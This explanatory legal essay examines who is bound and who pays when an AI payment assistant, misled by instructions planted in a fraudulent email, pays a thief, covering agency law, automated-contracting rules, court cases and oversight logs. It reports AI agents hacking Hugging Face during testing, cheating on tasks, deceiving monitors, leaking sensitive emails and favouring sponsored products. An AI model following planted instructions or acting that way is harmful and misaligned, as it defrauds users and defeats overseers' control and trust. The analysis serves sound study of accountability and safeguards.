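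### The elements of agency

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The legal principal shows that they want the agent to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the legal principal loyalty in everything connected with the job. For example, an agent may not take secret commissions or help the other side in a deal.

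Benefiting from someone's work does not make that person your agent. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, a case about an allegedly defamatory message on a website. A sponsor had given the site's operator $8,000 and may have expected something in return, but the operator was not its agent because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published.

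Alice's assistant does not meet the definition of an agent because it is not a person. The Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government, or an organization or other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment to section 1.04 rules out computer programs as principals or agents: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

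This requirement has little to do with intelligence. A child who is too young to make a binding contract can still make one as an adult's agent. A ship can't be an agent, although maritime law sometimes holds the ship itself liable.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes. It also notes that the Restatement cites only one article, from 2000, for its position and omits earlier opposing scholarship. The Restatement's definition of a person would already include software if a legislature gave software legal capacity.

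If the assistant counted as a person, it would easily meet some of the other elements. Alice clearly wants it to act for her, and it pays her debts with her money. She can give it instructions and withdraw them. Her control is incomplete, but so is a principal's control over a human agent. The Restatement notes that such an agent is not "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

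The assistant's own agreement is more doubtful. In the 1992 theory of authentication, a program can accept a delegation by sending a signed message, but sending it does not give the program the duties that a person takes on by agreeing to be an agent.

Loyalty raises a similar problem. The duty of loyalty follows from agency, and an agent who breaks it is still an agent. If Alice's bookkeeper takes bribes, he remains her agent and she can sue him. So evidence that AI agents sometimes behave disloyally doesn't show that they can't be legal agents. The greater difficulty is that if only the AI assistant owed the duty, Alice would have nobody to sue for the breach.

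### Actual and apparent authority

An agent's acts bind the legal principal if the agent has authority for them. The agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the legal principal's words or conduct that the legal principal wants the act done.

Apparent authority exists if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief comes from something the legal principal said or did, not just from the agent's own claims.

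DeMott illustrates this with *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006). Albert Arillotta emailed the railroad CSX that he wanted to buy old railcars for scrap. He took the cars apart and hauled them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, which shared its office with Arillotta and had given him an email address at its domain. The court held that the address showed some connection between Arillotta and Recovery Express but gave CSX no good reason to think he could buy railcars for the company. Otherwise, it reasoned, even a night watchman with a company email address could bind his employer to the same contracts as its president.

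Apparent authority can also bind a legal principal who has secretly limited an agent's powers. Thomas Edison's recording company told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent promised them unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. The company was liable because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

If Alice's bookkeeper were human, her case could depend on how convincing the email was. Under the Restatement, agents must interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. A bookkeeper who received a plausible notice from the supplier's real mailbox might reasonably believe that Alice wanted the new account paid, and would then have actual authority to pay it. The bookkeeper would lack that authority if they had ignored obvious warning signs.

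To apply the same test to the assistant, a court would have to decide what the assistant believed. As Kolt notes, how to establish what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question. A court could instead ask what a reasonable human bookkeeper would have believed after reading the same emails. This would make actual authority workable for software, but the court would be adapting the rule.

### How programs make contracts without agency

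Companies' computers were exchanging orders long before AI agents existed, and lawmakers made the resulting contracts valid without treating the computers as legal agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that most US states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each one. DeMott explains that, despite the name, an electronic agent is not a "person" under the act, and the official commentary describes it as a tool of whoever uses it. A federal statute on electronic signatures takes the same approach.

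UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, sets out a fuller version in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The commission adopted the text in July 2024 for countries to copy into their own legislation. Its main rules are these:

1. A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did.
2. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies.
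3. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
4. The action still belongs to that person if the outcome was unexpected.

The accompanying guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality." It advises courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In Alice's case, the company behind the assistant deploys it and controls most of its settings, but Alice asked for the payment and would have benefited from it. A court would probably choose Alice, because UNCITRAL distinguishes the person using a system from a company that offers it as a service.

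The Model Law's rule comes close to the channel model, since it treats the user as the source of whatever the program sends. (The Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's shopping agent a "tool" in August 2026, on the narrower question of who had accessed Amazon's computers.) But the channel model assumes that an agent carries its user's statements faithfully, while the Model Law assigns the order to Alice even if the assistant misread her request. The Model Law doesn't decide who finally pays for the mistake, and it leaves intact any claim Alice has against the company.

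For countries that want one, UNCITRAL includes an optional exception for unexpected actions. The other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The exception covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as the unpredictable output of AI systems. The parties can agree to a different rule.

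The Model Law has no force in a country that has not enacted it. A newer Commonwealth model law on digital trade is meant to help member countries adopt the Model Law and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

### Alice's payment under three rules

Under the simplest rule, the assistant is Alice's tool, and she is bound by whatever it does. She used it to send payments, so the order to pay account X is hers, and the bank may take the 480 euros from her account. She can still demand the money back from the thief, because the rule only settles whose order it was and doesn't entitle him to keep the proceeds of a fraud.

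A second rule would bind Alice only to actions within the authority she gave the assistant. The bank would have to show that "pay this month's invoices" covered an invoice with a new account number. The instruction covered it if she meant the assistant to follow whatever payment details her suppliers sent, but not if she meant it to pay her suppliers, because account X belongs to somebody else. This rule protects Alice, but the bank could lose money because of an instruction it never saw.

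The third rule binds Alice as far as the other side could reasonably rely on the assistant. The thief fails this test because he knew Alice did not want to pay him. The bank has a much better case. If Alice approved a delegation for payments of up to 500 euros and set no limit on payees, the bank's belief that the assistant could pay account X came from her own conduct. A delegation token would be good evidence of this because it records what she approved.

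The rules differ more clearly when the assistant goes further beyond its job, for example when it orders a payment of 600 euros or when planted text leads it to buy a printer from an honest shop.

| What the assistant does | Tool rule | Authority rule | Reliance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 480 euros paid into account X | Binds Alice | Depends on what her request covered | Binds Alice, because she set up the delegation |
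| Orders 600 euros paid into account X | Binds Alice | Does not bind her | Does not bind her if the bank knew the limit |
| Buys a 480-euro printer from an honest shop | Binds Alice | Does not bind her | Binds her only if she gave the shop reason to think the assistant could buy for her |

UNCITRAL's optional exception falls between the tool rule and the reliance rule. Under the exception, the shop could hold Alice to the printer order unless it had reason to know that she did not expect the order. Under apparent authority, the shop would have to point to something Alice had done, and the assistant's statement that it was buying for her would not count.

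If the assistant logs in with Alice's password, the bank believes that it is dealing with Alice, so apparent authority fits poorly. A related rule, estoppel, might apply instead. Under section 2.05, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a person who intentionally or carelessly leads an outsider to believe that a transaction is on that person's account can be liable if the outsider justifiably acts on the belief and loses by it. Sharing her password could count as careless on Alice's part, although a court might hesitate if the bank encouraged customers to use such assistants.

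The reliance rule suits delegated payments best, because it gives Alice a reason to tell the bank about her limits and the bank a reason to check them. It would work less well for an online shop that knows nothing about the customer's arrangements. Special laws on unauthorized payments might settle an actual dispute between Alice and her bank before any of these rules applied.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

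In contract law, the outcome sometimes depends on what a party knew, which is hard to establish if programs made the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether.

Quoine ran an exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices. With few offers left, the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and it bought ether for them at the best price available.

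That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that its software could keep running if there were too few offers to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

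Quoine argued that the sales were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known about it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when its software made the trades, so a majority of the judges looked to the knowledge of Boonen, who had programmed it. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that they did so because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer told it to do. This was true of B2C2's software, which was deterministic.

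The test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* adds that the relevant period ran from when the program was written until the contract was made. The lower court had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program.

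The court ruled against Quoine, finding that Boonen had no actual knowledge of a mistake. According to the Asia Law Network, the court also held that the buyers had misunderstood how the exchange worked, and that this kind of mistake did not undo the contracts.

This reasoning is hard to extend to an agent built on a language model. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so a court could ask him why. The model's developer trained the model, the assistant's maker wrote the harness, and Alice typed a request, but none of them chose account X or knew at the time that it existed. The agent is also less predictable than B2C2's deterministic software.

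UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed. It left the question to judges because contract laws vary so much. Under its optional exception, a court does not have to ask what the programmer knew. If the exception had applied in *Quoine*, the court would have asked whether the buyers could have expected such a price and whether B2C2 should have realized that they did not. The result might still have been the same, because the parties' agreement overrides the exception, and Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible.

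### Whether agency law should apply anyway

Some scholars think courts should treat AI agents as legal agents despite the Restatement. Kolt reports that Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), suggest considering them "constructive agents." A court could then apply agency rules without finding that the software had actually consented.

The main attraction of treating an AI agent as a legal agent is that agency law already deals with representatives who use their own judgment. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law allows for agents who exercise discretion and sometimes act against their instructions. A tool such as a fax machine does neither. John Fischer argued more simply in 1997 that if a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. For Alice, the practical benefit would be that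 the concept of authority would limit what the assistant could commit her to, replacing the rule that her tool always binds her.

Opponents reply that the resulting relationship would hardly resemble agency. Anthony Bellia argued this in 2001, partly because he thought software only followed its programming and exercised no judgment. That description doesn't fit current AI agents, but Shawn Bayern raises another objection, that agency law adds needless complications and new ambiguities when an algorithm does something unexpected.

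Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful in the cases where AI causes the most trouble. If an agent exceeds its actual and apparent authority, the legal principal is generally not liable, and the injured party can seek compensation from the agent. If the agent is software, the injured party has nobody to seek it from. The printer shop would face this problem under the authority rule, so anyone who wants to limit Alice's responsibility has to explain who will compensate the shop.

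The two sides may disagree less about simple programs than about highly autonomous ones. Kolt, drawing on Chopra and White, suggests that the case for agency law might grow stronger as agents become more autonomous. But Chesterman's objection also grows stronger, because an agent with more freedom has more ways to exceed its authority.

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and does not examine how courts should apply it directly. He identifies several: the agent may have information its user doesn't, its instructions are incomplete, it may serve someone else's interests, and it may pass work to other agents. A human agent normally needs the legal principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in emergencies. A designer could apply a similar rule before letting Alice's assistant hand her bank access to another program.

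Employers use pay and penalties to keep human agents honest, but these don't work on an AI agent that owns nothing. Developers could give an AI agent its own money and train it to care about losing that money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms that engineers should prevent. They would enforce many of the limits on an agent's authority through the interfaces that services offer to other programs, so a bank's interface could refuse payments to unapproved accounts. They find that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to address both in training. This approach is useful whether or not the law ever treats an AI agent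 as a legal agent, but a court would still need a rule for contracts that these safeguards fail to prevent.

### Many parties behind one agent

Agency law assumes that one legal principal instructs one agent, or that a more complicated arrangement can be divided into such pairs. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026) that AI agents don't fit this assumption. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes the harness, and the user adds a request. Each of them shapes what the agent does, and the user can't see or change most of that influence.

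Human agents can also be under shared control. The Restatement allows several legal principals to appoint the same agent, and a human bookkeeper also follows tax law and professional rules. But an AI agent's provider can influence how it weighs everyone's instructions, including the user's. A supplier might bribe Alice's bookkeeper but can't change how he thinks.

Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which most of 23 language models acting as shopping advisers recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner made an urgent request. A human who did this might be corrupt or careless, but the AI agents had no motive for disloyalty and failed to distinguish the owner from a stranger.

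Complete loyalty to the user would not be a good solution, because an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever its user asked could help that user commit crimes. Human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, so agency law allows some limits on loyalty. Provider rules that serve the provider's commercial interests are harder to justify, especially if users don't know about them.

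Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents can't reliably meet the duties of disclosure, care and obedience. They point to models that give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, miss instructions, or succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Some of this evidence comes from older models, and the argument would weaken if models became more reliable. Greater reliability would not solve the problem of divided control, because a very capable assistant could still follow instructions that Alice never sees.

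### Whether the company could be the agent

A company can be an agent in law even if its software can't. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI, which can sign contracts and pay damages, would be the author's legal agent.

The software could not be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent is personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the company to be the agent and take full responsibility for its software.

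For Alice, this would mean that the company behind her assistant owed her care and loyalty, and had money to repay her if it failed. But the company is her agent only if it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. LitAI offers to represent authors, whereas a company that sells an assistant may offer only access to software. Its terms of service may also limit what customers can claim. If those terms describe the assistant as a tool that Alice operates, a court might treat the company as her supplier and Alice as the one who sent the payment.

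## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Even if Alice's assistant bound her to the payment, she may be able to recover the 480 euros from someone else. The thief owes her the money but is probably hard to find. That leaves the company that sold her the assistant and the developer of the model inside it. If she has no good claim against either, she bears the loss herself. Her lawyer could try four routes, each based on a different idea of what the assistant is.

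| Route | Closest model | Who would pay | Alice's main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Principal, as an employee | The assistant's employer | She may be the employer |
| Negligence | Channel, as a tool | Whoever built, chose or supervised it carelessly | Proving what reasonable care required |
| Product liability | Component | The maker of the assistant or of the model | She lost only money |
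| Liability of the agent itself | Principal, as a legal person | The assistant, from its own assets or insurance | The law does not recognize it as a person |

### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines an employee for this purpose as an agent whose legal principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. Chang (2026) stresses in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, however rarely the employer uses it.

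A program is not a person and so can't be an employee, but a court could apply vicarious liability by analogy. It would then have to decide who the employer was. If it chose Alice, the rule would not help her recover the money she lost, because it compensates outsiders. She might also have to pay others, for example if the assistant defamed a supplier in an email. The rule would help her only if the company counted as the employer. That is plausible, because the company decides how the assistant works while Alice only gives it tasks, like a customer of an agency that hires out bookkeepers.

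The company would still owe nothing unless the assistant had acted wrongfully, and a careful human bookkeeper might also have paid a convincing false invoice.

An employer can also escape liability if the employee was pursuing a separate course of conduct and did not intend it to serve the employer. This test is hard to apply to software that starts a project nobody asked for, because a court would have to decide what the software intended.

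### Objective standards for agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way around that difficulty in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In many areas of law, liability depends on what the actor intended or knew.
2. Current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that people do.
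3. So a company might escape liability by giving an AI agent work that an employee used to do.
4. The people and organizations that design, deploy and use the agent are the ones responsible for its risks.
5. The law should therefore judge the agent's behavior by objective standards, and hold those people and organizations to them.

An objective standard can be a duty of reasonable care, a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or strict liability, which requires no carelessness. In Alice's case, a court could compare the assistant with a reasonable bookkeeper, as it could in a dispute over authority.

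Someone might dispute the second line as agents become more capable. The conclusion could still hold, because negligence law already judges people by objective standards even though they have intentions. Choosing the standard is harder. Software can instantly compare an account number with every earlier payment, so the standard of a human bookkeeper may be too lenient. But requiring the assistant never to make a mistake would amount to strict liability.

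### Negligence

If the assistant is a tool, the question is whether some person or company was careless in building, choosing or supervising it. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. It is careless to omit a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose again that a thief sends false invoices for 480 euros to 100,000 of the company's customers, and that one assistant in a thousand pays. For each customer:

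P × L = 0.001 × 480 = 0.48 euros

If Alice would have needed five minutes to check the account number, she was hardly careless to skip a precaution worth 48 cents. The company could protect all its customers with one payee check:

100,000 × 0.48 = 48,000 euros

If that check costs less than 48,000 euros, including the trouble it causes honest suppliers who change banks, the company was careless to leave it out. In that case, the company should bear the loss, even though the assistant is only a tool. The result would be different if the user had ignored a clear warning that the account had changed.

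Alice's claim could still fail. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the company's terms of service may limit what she can recover.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer recovered a purely financial loss in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a traveler could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline did not refund the difference.

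Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summarized this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website." He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

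Air Canada's argument was weak even if the chatbot resembled an employee, since companies are generally responsible for what their representatives tell customers in the course of their work. But a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada supplied little evidence. It did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it relied on. Barry Sookman's 2024 blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

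Alice could make a similar claim if the assistant had told her that account X belonged to her supplier and she had then approved the payment. Unlike Air Canada, the company could reply that the false information came from a criminal. Alice would then have to show that the company should have protected her against such criminals.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US case about job applicants raises a different possibility, that the company behind the software is the agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

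The federal laws against discrimination in hiring define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on that basis because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools. Lin saw no reason in the statutes to distinguish an "automated agent" from a human one, but she treated Workday as the employers' agent, and the software was how Workday did the delegated work.

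Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor is not their agent, it appears that nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Companies could then escape responsibility by handing decisions to "someone else (or here, artificial intelligence)."

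But she said a spreadsheet's maker would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the program to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the email service that delivers the rejections.

Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims proceed, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. Those claims use an objective standard, the kind that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

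#### Whether employers control Workday

Agency normally requires the legal principal to control the agent, and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that they keep enough control because they can switch features off, overrule individual results or end the contract. The power to end the contract may be weak evidence of control, since any customer can do that with a supplier. The power to overrule individual results is better evidence, but it also supports Workday's argument that the employers make the decisions.

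Chang would settle such cases by how much weight recruiters give the software's output. If they almost never depart from a recommendation, it is in effect a decision, and the vendor is an agent. A developer that merely publishes a model for others to run is not an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. This test would distribute responsibility sensibly, but a court can apply it only with evidence of what recruiters do.

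California adopted a similar rule in its October 2025 employment regulations. Chang explains that the regulations define "agent" to include any person who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even if an automated system makes the decisions.

#### Where the case stands

No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not give job applicants a disparate-impact claim. According to HR Dive, Workday noted that two federal appeals courts had reached that conclusion. Lin rejected the argument, and Workday asked for permission to appeal. In June she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock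 Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of applicants bringing age claims and to refuse class treatment for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge agency separately for each job. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

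*Mobley* is useful to Alice for its distinction between a spreadsheet and a decision-maker. Her assistant chose which account to pay, so it counts as a decision-maker, like Workday's software. But Mobley could rely on statutes that make agents directly liable, while Alice would need some other law that made the company responsible to her.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

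The statute removes a defense without creating a new claim. A plaintiff must still prove a case under existing law, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also introduce evidence that other people were at fault.

The company behind Alice's assistant could not defend itself by saying that the assistant chose account X on its own, but it could make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the choice. That argument would be unconvincing for prompt injection, because developers measure it and publish figures on it, but it might succeed for a new kind of failure.

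AB 316 also applies to users. If the assistant had ordered a printer that Alice didn't want and the shop sued her, she could not use the assistant's autonomy as a defense either.

### Product liability

A person injured by a defective product can recover damages from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

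Much of the directive fits claims about AI agents. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after sale when they judge this. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product, so a claimant could sue both the company that makes the assistant and the model's developer. Neither could reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as the author of a planted email, contributed to the harm. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely.

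The company and the developer would probably disagree about which part was defective. The company could point out that the model followed an instruction in an email. The developer could answer that no model resists every such instruction, that it had warned its customers of this, and that the company should have added a payee check. The better known the weakness is, the stronger the developer's answer, and the more responsibility shifts to the company that wrote the harness.

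But Alice cannot use the directive to recover her 480 euros, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the email had led the assistant to delete her family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them. Most US courts also exclude purely financial losses from strict product liability. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025, so Alice would depend on national negligence and contract law.

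### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also sue a company over the danger it creates, without seeking to recover any individual victim's loss. California brought such a suit against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's two main accusations are that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that it became a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. States have used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids.

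Bonta accuses OpenAI of its own misconduct, so he doesn't need to show that the AI agents intended anything or were legally OpenAI's agents. He writes that the models disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the people who monitor them, much as one might describe a bad employee, but his legal theory doesn't depend on that description. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. This resembles negligence reasoning, and it leaves little room for a defense based on the agents' autonomy.

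OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident. If other labs took the same precautions, that would help show OpenAI's were reasonable, but it would not settle the question, because an entire industry can be careless. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims in that suit.

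California wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits from the practices in dispute. A similar suit against the maker of Alice's assistant might force it to add a payee check for all its users, but would not necessarily get her money back.

### Legal duties without personhood

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law place duties directly on AI agents. Under their proposal, an AI agent could be a legal actor, which has duties, without being a legal person, which can also have rights such as owning property and suing. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to.

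O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about what they call AI henchmen, agents that would loyally commit crimes for whoever controls them. Punishing the human afterwards may not be enough, especially if that person is a powerful official who is hard to prosecute. They want AI agents, above all those in government, to refuse illegal orders, as human subordinates sometimes do.

A duty can matter even for an AI agent that can't pay damages or go to prison, because it can work as a design requirement that engineers train and test for and regulators enforce against the developer. It could also repair the analogy with employment, since an employer is vicariously liable only when an employee has broken a duty, and under this proposal an AI agent would have duties it could break.

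Designers would still need to decide which laws count and what the agent should do when the law is unclear. An agent that refused every doubtful request would not be very useful. In a country with unjust laws, an agent that obeyed the law could help enforce them.

The proposal would do little to protect Alice. She asked for nothing illegal, and her assistant did not know it was helping a thief. A duty not to assist fraud would protect her only if it included a duty to check for fraud, which again raises the question of reasonable care.

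### Legal personhood with assets or insurance

If the assistant were a legal person with its own money, Alice could sue it directly, without having to work out whether the harness, the model or the company's instructions were to blame. Compulsory insurance could pay her quickly, and insurers might charge less for assistants that check account numbers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots. Experts in AI and law objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

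Most of these benefits don't require personhood. In many countries car owners must carry insurance, and an injured pedestrian can claim on it even though the car is not a person. A legislature could likewise require anyone who sells payment assistants to insure them.

Legal personhood would give an AI agent its own assets from which to pay claims, but its creator would have reason to keep those assets small. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi found that its owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could similarly use AI systems with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability.

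A shared fund could also run short, because copies of a model tend to fail in the same way. If the thief's 100,000 emails led 100 assistants to pay and the fund held 10,000 euros, each victim would recover only 100 of the 480 euros they lost.

Some US states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so by statute in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognizing it. These laws may be avoidable. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing business law could let software control a limited liability company. The company would then be the legal person, so the statutes' wording about AI might not apply.

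### Whether calling an agent a principal shifts the blame

A common objection to the principal model is that when an assistant has its own name and credentials, the company that made it can blame the assistant for harm.

The cases give little support to the fear that companies could escape liability by blaming their AI agents. Air Canada tried something similar and lost, and California now forbids the defense. In *Mobley*, the language of agency let applicants sue a defendant they might not otherwise have been able to sue, and the employers remained liable too. If courts treated AI agents like employees, companies would be worse off than under negligence, because they would have to pay even when they had taken reasonable care.

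Companies have found it more useful to describe the agent in the opposite way, as a tool. Workday calls itself a software vendor, and Perplexity persuaded an appeals court that its shopping agent was the customer's tool. This description makes the user the obvious one to blame when an agent causes harm.

The objection is right about legal personhood, since a thinly funded artificial person could absorb claims that its maker would otherwise have to pay. A security identity does not have this effect, but it produces evidence that a company could use against Alice. Her delegation token correctly records that she allowed payments to any account, but it doesn't show that the company was right to offer her a permission without a payee limit.

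Contracts can shift a loss after the law has assigned it. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates with its more than ten thousand business customers over who will cover legal claims, and sees this as the proper way to divide the risk. Alice has no such bargaining power and accepts the company's terms. The EU directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers, which do not include Alice's loss of 480 euros.

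## What each model implies for oversight, tested on the incidents of 2026

Someone who oversees an AI agent needs a record of what it did, a say in its riskier actions and a way to stop it. How they get these depends on whether the designer modeled the agent as a principal, a component or a channel.

### Three records of one payment

If the assistant pays the thief through Alice's own login, the bank's log has one line:

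```
Alice paid 480 euros to account X
```

If the assistant has its own identity, the line is longer:

```
Agent 7f3a for Alice paid 480 euros to account X (limit 500)
```

A harness that treats the model as an untrusted component can keep a trace:

```
request    Alice: "pay this month's invoices"
input      email 14, from the supplier's address
proposal   pay 480 euros to account X (number from email 14)
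policy     allowed: within 500 euros; no rule on payees
result     payment sent
```

The record "Alice paid" is misleading because Alice never chose account X. "Agent for Alice paid" is accurate but doesn't show where the account number came from. The trace shows that it came from the email, and that there was no rule on payees. In its guide for companies, OpenAI asks for evidence that connects the person who started the work to the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. In Alice's case, that evidence also has to include the email.

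The trace contains parts of Alice's mail, so whoever keeps it must protect it. It belongs to the company behind the assistant, and the bank will see it only if the company shares it.

The models also differ in what needs approval and who can stop the agent:

| Model | What needs approval | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for the user's commands | The login; everything after it counts as Alice's own act | Alice or the bank can end the session, which cuts off Alice too |
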